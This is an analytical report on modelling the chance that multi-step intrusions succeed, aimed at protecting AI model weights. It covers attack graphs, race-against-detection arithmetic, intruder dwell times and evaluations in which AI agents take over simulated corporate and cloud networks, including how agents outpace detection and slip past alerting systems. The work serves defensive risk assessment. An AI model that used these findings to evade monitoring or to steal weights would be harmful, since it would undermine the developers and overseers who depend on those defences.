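*An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with what attackers did. Sommestad and Sandström knew of no earlier test of this kind. They set up networks for eight fictitious organisations, with 199 target machines and simulated employees who opened every attachment and clicked every link. Two teams of security specialists, from Sweden's defence research agency and its armed forces, then attacked the networks for 48 hours using only public tools.

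| MulVAL's prediction of full control | Machines | Attackers gained full control |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to take over a machine if MulVAL had rated the takeover impossible. The main problem was MulVAL's inputs. On all 34 machines that were taken over despite this rating, the attackers used flaws that the vulnerability scanner had missed. Adding the missing flaws by hand fixed only seven of the 34 predictions, because MulVAL treated remote exploits as giving an attacker only an ordinary user's access, whereas these flaws gave full control. When Sommestad and Sandström corrected this too, MulVAL predicted all 40 takeovers. Counting any level of access as a takeover also predicted all 40, but it wrongly included most of the machines that the attackers had failed to take over.

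The result is less damning than the table suggests. A single Windows flaw that the scanner missed accounted for 24 of the 40 takeovers, so the errors were far from independent. Some of the 74 machines that MulVAL wrongly predicted would fall might have fallen with more time. But the test still shows that a graph can understate risk even when the arithmetic is right, because a route that depends on a flaw the scanner missed adds nothing to the total.

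The test covered only whether a takeover was possible, so it can't show whether a calculated probability such as 47% is accurate. To check that, researchers would need many targets with calculated risks of about 47% and a count of how many were taken over. Other evaluations have used easier standards. Homer and colleagues compared their results with an administrator's judgement, and Matthews and colleagues compared theirs with published answers for the same graphs. A Swedish student thesis, *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, evaluated a related tool with a Turing test, which at best shows that the tool's assessments resemble a human expert's.

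### Graphs drawn by language models

Researchers now use language models to build attack graphs, which could make it easier to include weaknesses that scanners miss. *MM-AttacKG* (2025) uses models that interpret both images and text. *CVE2AP* (2026) uses language models to write attack paths in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, so a planning program can check whether each step's conditions hold. *ATAG* (2025) applies attack graphs to software built from AI agents, and *GARAGE* (2026) examines how much of attack graph construction language models can automate.

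*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares attack graphs from several language models with those of human experts in five security exercises. The models' graphs included 70% to 90% of the key nodes in the experts' graphs. They mostly left out finer details, such as the attacker's early reconnaissance and the final report, which probably make little difference to the chance of success.

The exercises were also simple. In one, the models' graphs had seven nodes, only one of them a vulnerability. Longer routes leave more room for error. If a model has an 80% chance of finding each of five essential nodes, independently, it will find all five only about a third of the time. The estimated chance of success will be too high if the graph omits a condition that a step needs, and too low if it omits an alternative way to reach a condition.

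## What changes when steps can be retried, run in parallel or reordered?

Intruders often retry a step that fails, but an attack graph gives each step a single chance of success, as if they tried it only once. Suppose each deceptive email has a 5% chance of getting a password and a 1% chance of getting the attacker caught. An attacker who keeps sending emails until one of these happens will get a password 83% of the time (5 / (5 + 1)). The chance of completing the step therefore depends on how long the attacker can keep trying before the defender notices.

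Retrying a step helps only if failures are partly due to chance. If the company doesn't have the weakness the step exploits, every retry will fail. RAND's scores don't show which case applies.

### A race against detection

The simplest model that includes time treats each step as a race. The attacker completes the step at a constant average rate of λ per day, and the defender detects the attacker at a constant average rate of δ per day. At any moment, the next event is more likely to be a success than a detection in the ratio λ to δ, so the chance that the attacker finishes first is:

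λ / (λ + δ)

If the step takes 5 days on average and detection takes 30, the completion rate λ is 1/5 per day and the detection rate δ is 1/30 per day. The attacker then completes the step undetected with probability 6/7, or 86%. For a route of four such steps, the probability of completing them all undetected is (6/7)⁴, or 54%.

Now suppose the first step gives the attacker a foothold that cuts each of the other three steps to one day, perhaps because internal documents show where everything is. The chance of success at each of those steps rises to 30/31, and the whole route succeeds 78% of the time (6/7 × (30/31)³). The foothold saves the attacker 12 days on average, which leaves the defender less time to notice.

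In this model the attacker never gives up, so every route eventually succeeds unless the attacker is detected. Slowing the attacker down therefore protects the weights only if the defender can detect intruders. Doubling the length of all four 5-day steps cuts the attacker's chance of success from 54% to 32%, and so does detecting intruders twice as fast.

Constant rates imply that the times follow an exponential distribution, so a step that averages five days is equally likely to finish tomorrow whether the attacker started it yesterday or three weeks ago. This is unrealistic for most steps, but it makes little difference to the result. If each of the four steps took exactly five days, the chance of completing the route would be 51%. The same assumption about detection matters much more. If the defender always noticed the intruder exactly 30 days after the attack began, the chance would be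 85%, because the defender could no longer detect the intruder early. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) allows for other patterns by giving the attacker a time window of random length. The attacker completes a route if the window is long enough for all its steps.

An intrusion can also continue after it is detected, which the race leaves out. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the past year's investigations by Google's incident response business Mandiant, describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that attackers install on network appliances (Kutscher, 2026). It routinely survives restarts and standard clean-ups.

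If the attacker sets up two footholds during the first step and the defender's first discovery removes only one, the attacker can survive one detection during the last three steps. This raises the chance of success for four 5-day steps from 54% to 77%, which is almost as much as the attacker gained from the faster steps. If the first discovery alerts the defender, so that finding the second foothold takes only 5 days on average, the chance rises only to 63%.

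### Starting again

A detected attacker can also start over. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) models an attack on a power grid that starts with a deceptive email and ends with control of grid equipment. Each hour, the attacker moves to the next step, stays at the current one, or gets caught and returns to the start. The probabilities of these outcomes come from published research and expert opinion, and Outkin and colleagues describe them as rough approximations.

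In a single attempt, the attacker has about a 4% chance of reaching the goal without being caught. If they could never stay at a step for another hour, the same probabilities would give about 2%. However, a failed attempt usually sets the attacker back little, because about three-quarters of attempts end before the victim's computer runs any malicious code. Against the same defences, an attacker who starts again after every failure needs on average about 25 attempts and 100 hours to reach the goal, which is less than a week.

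The 100-hour figure depends on the defender learning nothing from catching the same attacker two dozen times. A real company would probably tighten its defences well before then. But Outkin and colleagues also assume that a detected attacker has to start over, although they recognise that a defender may only push an attacker back part of the way. An attacker who kept some progress would need less time.

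### Overlapping and reordering steps

An operation with enough people can work on several steps at once. Suppose an attacker needs both a password and a network connection, and each takes 5 days on average. Getting one and then the other takes 10 days on average and succeeds before detection 73% of the time. Working on both at once takes 7.5 days on average and succeeds 79% of the time. If either one is enough, trying for both at once raises the chance of success from 86% to 92%.

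These gains depend on two simultaneous attempts being no easier to notice than one. If twice the activity doubles the rate of detection, both gains disappear, and the attacker only saves time. A stealthy state operation might therefore take its steps one at a time even if it has the staff to do them all at once.

Reordering helps an attacker who can move a step out of the defender's sight. Outkin and colleagues note that attackers can do some of the work on their own systems, such as modifying a stolen file before putting it back. If an attacker can do one of the four 5-day steps on their own systems before the intrusion starts, only three expose them to detection, and the chance of success rises from 54% to 63%. An analyst with only a single probability for each step would see no difference, because multiplying the same four numbers in another order gives the same product.

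### Attackers who remember

Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche (1996) studied how attackers switch between routes. In *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security*, they represented a computer system as a privilege graph. Each node is a set of privileges, such as everything one user can do, and each arrow is a way to get from one set to another. Some arrows are security flaws, such as an easily guessed password, while others are ordinary conveniences. For example, Unix users could let a colleague log in to their account without a password, but anyone who took over the colleague's account could then log in too.

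Dacier and colleagues compared the graph of possible routes to a maze with transparent, locked doors. The attacker can see only into the next rooms, remembers every room already visited, and can work on several locks at once. The time needed to break each lock is exponentially distributed. In one example, an ordinary user would take a week on average to take over a particular account directly. When they included every route, the average fell to about two days, mainly because of a route through five other accounts.

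In *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche compared attackers with "total memory" to "memoryless" ones. An attacker with total memory can return to any attack they passed over earlier. A memoryless attacker considers only the attacks available from the latest set of privileges, so they never turn back from a bad choice.

For each kind of attacker, Ortalo and colleagues calculated the mean effort to security failure (METF), which is the average effort needed to reach the target. Effort combines time, skill, tools and computing power. From state k, where the attacker holds a particular set of privileges:

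METFₖ = Eₖ + Σ Pₖᵢ × METFᵢ

Eₖ is the average effort spent in state k, which equals one divided by the sum of the success rates of all the attacks available there. Pₖᵢ is the chance that the attacker's next state is i, and the sum covers every possible next state.

Suppose one route to the target has two steps of 5 days each. A new flaw opens a second route, with an easy first step that takes 1 day and a hard second step that takes 50. Measuring effort in days gives the following results, with detection again averaging 30 days:

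| Situation | Average time to target | Chance of arriving before detection |
|---|---|---|
| First route only | 10 days | 73% |
| Both routes, attacker with memory | 8.8 days | 76% |
| Both routes, memoryless attacker | 43 days | 44% |

The memoryless attacker follows the easy first step into the slow route five times out of six, so the new flaw seems to make the system safer. The attacker with memory also keeps working on the first route, and the flaw helps them slightly. An analyst who models intruders as memoryless could therefore conclude that leaving the flaw open improves security.

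### Thirteen months on a real system

Ortalo and colleagues tested these measures on a network of more than a hundred workstations with about 700 users. Their software scanned the shared file system every day from June 1995 to July 1996 for 13 common types of Unix weakness, producing 385 daily graphs. It then calculated how hard it would be for an ordinary user to gain full control of the system or join the administrators' group. The researchers didn't ask anyone to fix the weaknesses because they wanted to see how the measures responded to natural changes.

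Whenever a new weakness appeared on its own, the effort for an attacker with memory fell, as it should, but the memoryless measure sometimes rose. In October 1995, for example, one user let everyone edit the file that controlled who could log in to their account without a password. For an attacker trying to join the administrators' group, this lowered the effort with memory but raised the memoryless measure.

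The easiest route changed only three times in 13 months across the two targets, so tracking it missed most of what happened. The number of routes changed constantly, but often with little change in the effort an intrusion required.

The software could calculate the effort for an attacker with memory only when there were fairly few routes. When someone set the wrong permissions on an important start-up file, nearly every user's account became a stepping stone to the target. The number of routes jumped, so the software could no longer calculate this better measure, and the memoryless measure wrongly indicated that security had improved. *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (Ortalo et al., 1999), a later version of the study, extended the monitoring to nearly two years.

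The experiment is good evidence that a model should let attackers remember what they have gained. It can't show whether the effort estimates were right, because Ortalo and colleagues had too few real attacks to compare them with. They assigned each weakness one of four success rates, each ten times lower than the one before, and called these levels "rather arbitrary". Their model also leaves out detection and assumes the attacker never gives up.

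### Estimating time to compromise

Later models replaced abstract effort with time to compromise, the time an attacker needs to gain some level of control over a component. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, distinguished three situations:

- The attacker already has a working exploit for a known flaw, and needs one working day.
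- The component has a known flaw but the attacker has no exploit ready, and needs 5.8 days for each flaw they try.
- The component has no known flaw the attacker can use, so the attacker has to find a new one or wait for someone else to.

New flaws appear about every 30 days in this model, and less skilled attackers can use fewer of them. An expert therefore takes 21 days on average to compromise a component with no known flaws, and a novice takes 193. With ten known flaws, the expert needs about four days. Patching all ten would cut the expert's chance of beating a 30-day detection time from 88% to 59%. This is more believable than an attack graph built only from known flaws, in which patching cuts the risk to zero.

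McQueen and colleagues also applied the model to an industrial control system before and after a security upgrade that removed 86% of the system's known flaws. But the main attack path ran through a component that lost only 42% of its flaws, and the time needed to compromise it rose by 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill.

McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs rested on little evidence. They chose the one-day figure "somewhat arbitrarily", partly from an experiment in which pairs of amateurs needed about four hours per break-in. One expert judged which of 20 sampled flaws each level of attacker could exploit. The 5.8 days was the average time between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of exploit code, and it is now badly out of date. Kutscher estimates the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which means attackers often strike before the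 vendor has released a fix.

### Simulating whole intrusions

*A Meta Language for Threat Modeling and Attack Simulations* (Johnson, Lagerström and Ekstedt, 2018) introduced the Meta Attack Language (MAL). Analysts use MAL to describe a type of system once and then build attack graphs for specific systems of that type. The description lists the kinds of asset, the attack steps possible on each, and the defences that block those steps. Each step can have a probability distribution for the time it takes.

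*System Attack Modeling Techniques Critical Information Infrastructure* (2021) describes how a simulation turns the times for individual steps into a time for the whole intrusion. The computer draws a random time for each step and adds it to the earliest time the attacker could start that step. The attacker can start when the first of the earlier steps finishes if any one of them is enough, or when the last finishes if all are needed. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of times to reach the target.

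The four 5-day steps take 20 days on average, but one attempt in ten finishes within 9 days and one in ten takes more than 33. The distribution is more useful than the average for working out how quickly a developer's security team must react. If the team always found and removed an intruder on day 14, 31% of attempts would succeed before then.

Distributions also show the effect of a deadline. RAND gives an OC4 operation a year, so a rating for one vector presumably already allows for retries during that year. But the steps of a route have to share the time. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of finishing each of four steps within a year of starting it, at a constant rate. Multiplying gives a 41% chance for the route, but the chance of finishing all four in sequence within one year is only 8%, so multiplying overstates the combined risk. The error is much smaller if the steps take only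 weeks and the 20% of attempts that fail do so because the target lacks the weakness.

*The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) turns such a graph into a game in which a defender can respond during the attack. The defender can block future steps but can't undo completed ones, so the attacker keeps every foothold. In the simple race, by contrast, one detection removes them all. Most real clean-ups probably fall somewhere in between.

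Researchers modelled a test network of 37 virtual machines and trained attackers and defenders by trial and error. A simple hand-written defence worked best when alerts were perfect, but one of the trained defenders did better when some alerts were false or missed. The trained defenders performed much worse against a trained attacker, which they hadn't faced before. A detection rate measured against ordinary intruders may therefore overstate how often defenders would detect an intruder who adapts to the defences.

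The simulation's results depend on the quality of its inputs. Nyberg and colleagues took the machines and users from an inventory of the network, but the inventory didn't list software flaws, so they assumed one on every machine. They tested the agents only in the simulator. Other researchers have tried to improve the estimates of time. The thesis *A Framework and Calculation Engine for Modeling and Predicting the Cyber Security* includes studies of which distributions best fit the time needed to compromise a computer and of how much effort it takes to find new flaws in web applications. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*, updated the time-to-compromise measure for industrial equipment.

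### How long intruders go undetected

Detection is better documented. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median dwell time (how long an intruder is present before detection) was 14 days in the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days, and cases involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor averaged 393.

If detection happens at a constant rate, the average is the median divided by 0.69. The race model then gives:

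| Detection time based on | Average | Four 5-day steps | One 5-day step, then three 1-day steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All investigations | 20 days | 41% | 69% |
| Espionage | 176 days | 89% | 96% |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 days | 95% | 98% |

Spies may go undetected for longer partly because they work slowly. But even if each of the four steps took 20 days, a group with the average detection time for espionage would finish undetected 65% of the time. With the same detection time, an intruder who already has access but waits 60 days for a better model to finish training would remain undetected 71% of the time, compared with 14% if detection took 30 days on average.

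Dwell times are an imperfect measure of how well defenders detect intruders. In 14% of Mandiant's investigations, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers themselves. In those cases, dwell time measures how long the attackers took to finish. The data also leaves out intrusions that nobody discovered, which makes detection look faster than it is. But a developer with strong monitoring might detect intruders much faster than the companies in Mandiant's sample did.

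The time between steps can also be very short. The median time between one group breaking in and passing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. A security team may therefore have no time to deal with a minor alert before the second group has access.

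## What do tests of complete attack chains show?

Failed intrusions rarely become public, so published incidents can't show how often a chain of steps succeeds. Researchers can measure that rate in tests of AI agents, because every failure is visible to them. An agent is an AI model that runs commands and uses the results to choose what to try next. Researchers can run it against the same simulated network repeatedly, which would be very expensive with teams of human experts.

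### A 32-step intrusion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an intruder needs 32 steps to take over the whole network, which has about 20 machines in four subnets. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The chain begins after the intruder has got in, so the chance of completing it is conditional on already having a foothold. Nobody defends the network, and setting off alerts carries no penalty.

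*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which AISI published in March 2026, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens per run, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The best single run reached step 22. On a second range, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

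In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step chain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On expert-level challenges that each test a single skill, it succeeded 73% of the time.

If all 32 steps on the range were as hard as an expert challenge, and the steps were independent, Mythos Preview would finish about once in 24,000 runs (0.73³²). Most of the steps are presumably far easier. The whole chain was about as hard for this model as four expert challenges in a row, which it would complete 28% of the time (0.73⁴). An analyst who calculated the completion rate from only the number of steps and the model's 73% success rate on expert challenges would have underestimated it by a factor of several thousand.

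### Are the steps equally hard?

A natural next guess is that the 32 steps are independent and equally hard, and that a run ends at the first step the model can't complete. If q is the chance of completing each step, then:

q³² = 0.30, so q ≈ 96%

The chance of completing at least k steps is qᵏ, and adding these chances gives the average number of steps completed:

q + q² + … + q³² = q × (1 − q³²) / (1 − q) ≈ 18

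Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but ten runs are too few to show whether the difference is real. Under this model, single runs have a standard deviation of about 12 steps, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of nearly 4. An average of 22 or more would occur by chance about one time in six. The true completion rate is also uncertain. A rate of 45% would predict an average of about 22 steps and would still produce three or fewer complete runs 27% of the time.

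AISI's time estimates give a better reason to doubt that the steps are equally hard. At the time of the March tests, AISI estimated that an expert would need 14 hours for the whole chain, with about 6 of those hours spent on the 22 steps completed in the best run. That works out at about 16 minutes for each of those steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten. If the later steps are harder, more of the failures occur near the end, and the average number of steps completed is higher for any given completion rate.

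The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that a stall could mean either that the model lacked the skill for a particular step or that it could no longer sustain a long plan. In the first case, one step would be the bottleneck, while in the second, every long chain would be harder than its individual steps suggest.

The difference matters for predicting how the next model will perform. Suppose 31 of the steps were certain and step 19 had a 30% chance. The completion rate would again be 30%, and the average attempt would complete 22 steps. A new model that always completed step 19 would finish every time. If all 32 steps had a 96% chance instead, making one of them certain would raise the completion rate only from 30% to 31%.

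In the test behind the 96%, an agent can also retry a step until its tokens run out, and nobody is trying to catch it, so the figure is not the chance that a single try succeeds. Any completion rate therefore applies to a particular token budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that newer models usually do better at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can increasingly understate what they can do. They also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that shared the same budget. Splitting the budget helped least on software and mathematics tasks, where an agent's earlier work carries over within an attempt. Earlier work also carries over in a chain of intrusion steps, where an agent that starts afresh loses its footholds.

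An attacker whose run fails can start again. If 30% of runs succeed and no one notices the failures, the attacker needs 3.3 runs on average. An undefended network is therefore not much safer at a 30% completion rate than at 100%.

### From an undefended network to a hardened one

Other models soon finished The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher figures for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the industrial range, Cooling Tower. In December, AISI published results for a much harder range called Zero Energy.

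| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished |
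| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The smaller differences in the table mean little, because a model with a true completion rate of 45% would complete six or more of ten runs about as often as three or fewer. The jump on Zero Energy, from no successes to success in every run, is far too large to be chance.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more closely than The Last Ones does. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. A security company helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. The agent's goal was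 to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. RAND's amateur attacker has up to $1,000, almost six times the cost of a median run. But an amateur couldn't simply have bought this result, because AISI had turned off the safeguards meant to stop the public version from helping with attacks. Anyone can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, however. In July, AISI found that the best of these models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, though it didn't predict whether they would match the most recent jumps.

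*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several other features that made the test easier than a real intrusion. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or incident responders. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users, and its software lacked the latest updates. But the result may also be too low, since AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve it.

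The main caveat is that a network misconfiguration let the agents reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines. They could skip some of the early steps, so a success rate of 100% doesn't apply to the route AISI intended. The misconfiguration also shows how routes can arise without anyone intending them. AISI and its partners had tried to build a secure network, and an attack graph drawn from the design would have left this link out.

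The misconfiguration was also present in every run, so it was a common cause of their results. If runs differed only by chance, 12 successes out of 12 would suggest a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. But 12 runs on one network provide almost no evidence of how often a model would succeed on others. A developer would need to test on many networks to learn that.

### Single tasks against whole scenarios

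Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, measured both single skills and complete operations for two of the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the average success rates:

| Type of test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
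| Complete multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol already did well on most single tasks, so the newer model had little room to improve on them, but the success rate on complete scenarios more than doubled. Most of the change therefore didn't show in the single-task scores. Small gains at each step can produce a large gain over a whole chain. In a chain of ten independent steps with equal chances of success, raising the chance at each step from 88% to 95% raises the chance of completing the chain from about 28% to 60%.

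The scenarios use attack trees, which set out the conditions that each step requires. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to order them or recover from their own errors. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the operational risk. But these failures suggest the opposite. If a model can carry out every step but loses track of the operation, its single-task scores overstate its chance of completing the chain. This was true of GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, which scored 94% and 85% on single-task tests but 27% on complete chains.

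### People with AI assistance

In a randomised trial, AI made much less difference to human attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the trial, which AISI commissioned and RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants received cybersecurity challenges that formed three complete attack chains. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

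The trial generally found no statistically significant gain from AI in completing the chains. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among participants with technical experience. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference wasn't significant either. The models' safeguards also hindered AI users, half of whom reported refusals.

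A trial of this size can detect only large effects on completion. Even if all 157 people had tried the same chain and about half had finished it, a difference of less than about 16 percentage points would not have been significant. Effects on hard chains are even more difficult to detect. Suppose a chain has five steps and AI raises the chance of completing each one from 30% to 45%. The chance of completing the whole chain rises more than sevenfold, but only from 0.2% to 1.8%. With about 78 people in each group, each group would likely have one completion or none. Researchers would have to measure the steps separately to see the improvement.

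Within the chains, Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions, which they attributed to AI giving novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Help with the first step could still greatly affect how many people complete the whole chain. If AI doubled the number of people who passed the first step, and the newcomers were as capable as the rest at the later steps, twice as many would finish. But people who need help with the first step are probably weaker at the later ones too, so the gain would be smaller.

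### Agents on the same challenges

RAND's result was soon out of date. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code agents, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial were allowed up to eight hours. The researchers' instructions to the agents contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a human stepped in only to deal with frozen programs.

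The retest changed both the models and how people used them. In the trial, a person asked a chatbot for advice and had to carry it out, whereas an agent does the work itself. It isn't clear how much each change contributed to the improvement. But the cause hardly matters for a novice attacker, because newer models and agents became available together.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Human intruders reuse each other's footholds in the same way. Because the second agent's result depends on what the first left behind, researchers who want to know how hard a chain is from the beginning have to restore the target between runs. If a company cleans up only part of an intrusion, the next agent may need less time and money than in any benchmark.

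### A five-step chain in AISI's own cloud

AISI has also tested models on a copy of the platform it built for its own researchers, in a two-week exercise described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The copy had the same defences as the original but contained no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. Their position was close to that of an insider at an AI company, or an intruder who has taken over an employee's account.

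One model found a way to do it that required five separate steps, using less than £150 of tokens. (AISI calls the steps "independent", meaning distinct rather than statistically independent.) AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The underlying flaw also affected the real platform, and AISI has since fixed it.

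The models also rated the severity of each flaw they reported. They labelled more flaws "high" or "critical" when reviewing source code than with any other method. An experienced engineer found that many of these were less serious than labelled or could not be exploited in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and other parts of the code already protected against some of the rest. Checking the reports took so much skilled time that source code review, which had looked like the easiest method, became the most demanding.

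Rating flaws in isolation went wrong in both directions because the danger of a flaw depends on the rest of the system. The labels were too high when a defence elsewhere made a flaw harmless, and a review of one setting at a time would probably have missed the chain. The agents that found the chain worked on the running platform, where a step would fail if another defence blocked it.

One case can't show how common such chains are, and AISI would have been less likely to publish an exercise that found nothing. The £150 excludes staff time and other models' attempts. The tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

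### Passive targets and known solutions

These tests are most useful for the part of a route that comes after the first foothold. They measure the completion rate for a stated model and budget, and the time and money each attempt takes. A developer could use these figures in an estimate for its own network, but most of the tests measure only the attacker's ability. RAND's ratings also allow for the possibility that the target lacks the needed weakness or that the attacker is unwilling to try.

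The designers of The Last Ones planted a route, so the weakness certainly exists, and an agent told to attack almost always tries. If half of comparable companies had no such route, the completion rate across all of them would fall from 30% to 15%. Zero Energy and AISI's cloud platform had no planted route, so they are better evidence that routes exist in systems that careful people built. But two systems are far too few to estimate how many others have one.

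The tests also leave out most of what a defender could do during an attack. If GPT-6.2 Astra needs an average of 15.4 hours to finish, and detection takes an average of 20 days, as in Mandiant's investigations, the agent has a 97% chance of finishing first under the race model. The defender would have to detect it in an average of 15.4 hours to cut that chance to 50%. An agent that tries thousands of things quickly may be much easier to notice than a patient human. In the cloud exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the autonomous agents did, but a more advanced one flagged some of their more aggressive behaviour.

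Irregular's results suggest that the lack of active defenders in these tests is important. GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at complete scenarios but hardly better at evasion, the skill that matters least when no one is trying to detect the attack. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with defenders who can detect an attack and respond to it. These tests would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill, so a completion rate measured against one security team might not apply to another.

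## When do per-vector ratings overstate the risk?

Several conventions behind RAND's ratings raise the scores. If they raise them enough, a developer who relies on the ratings could overestimate the risk of a combined intrusion, and the claim that such ratings understate it would be wrong.

### Prerequisites already in the score

RAND asked its experts, when rating each vector, to account for any attacks that must come before it. If they did, the score for the last vector on a route already covers most of the route, so the ratings don't leave combinations out. The figure comes out too low only if a reader multiplies the scores, which counts the early steps twice.

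The same convention can also make a combined estimate too high. In the earlier example, an attacker has a 70% chance of getting in and a 50% chance of both getting in and expanding that access. A reader who treats these as independent would calculate an 85% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.3 × 0.5). The true figure is 70%, because the attacker can't expand access without first getting in.

The size of the problem depends on whether the experts followed the instruction, and the printed scores don't show whether they did. A lone professional (OC2) scores 4 for social engineering and 3 for expanding illegitimate access. If the second score includes getting in through social engineering, the chance of doing both is 40–60%. If the experts assumed the attacker was already inside, the chance is 24–48%. For a two-step route, the difference is a little less than one band on RAND's scale.

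However, the instruction covers only what must come before a vector, not what the attacker needs alongside it, such as a decryption key from another system, or afterwards, such as a way to move terabytes of weights out unnoticed. The last score on a route therefore rarely equals the chance that the whole theft succeeds.

### Useful steps and complete thefts

RAND counts any step that directly helps the attacker, so a vector can score high even when theft is unlikely. Suppose an operation has an 80% chance of completing a useful first step and then needs three more steps, each with a 50% chance of success if the previous one worked. Its chance of stealing the weights is 10%.

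A score also reflects the easiest useful result, while a route may need a particular one. If a deceptive email has a 60% chance of yielding some employee's password, but only one employee in ten can reach the weight servers, the chance of getting a password that opens those servers may be only 6%. RAND's list leaves out steps that don't directly bring the attacker closer to the weights, presumably including scouting the target and staying hidden, so a route built only from the listed vectors can look easier than it is.

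These are good reasons not to read a score as the chance of theft, but they are weaker objections to calculating a route step by step, because that calculation requires a figure for partial progress. An attacker can also choose the rest of the route after seeing what the first step yielded, so a password that doesn't give access to the weight servers may still be useful.

### An attacker who may not exist

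RAND's fuller definition scores each vector for the most capable attacker in the class. This inflates combined estimates most at OC3, which includes both insiders and criminal groups. OC3 scores 4, or 60–80%, both for planting a malicious device on the premises and for finding and exploiting a zero-day. Suppose a route needs both:

| Attacker | Plants the device | Exploits a zero-day | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
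| Insider | 70% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Criminal group | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Best of each, as in the OC3 column | 70% | 70% | 49% |

Multiplying the OC3 scores would give a figure seven times too high for the criminal group and 14 times too high for the insider.

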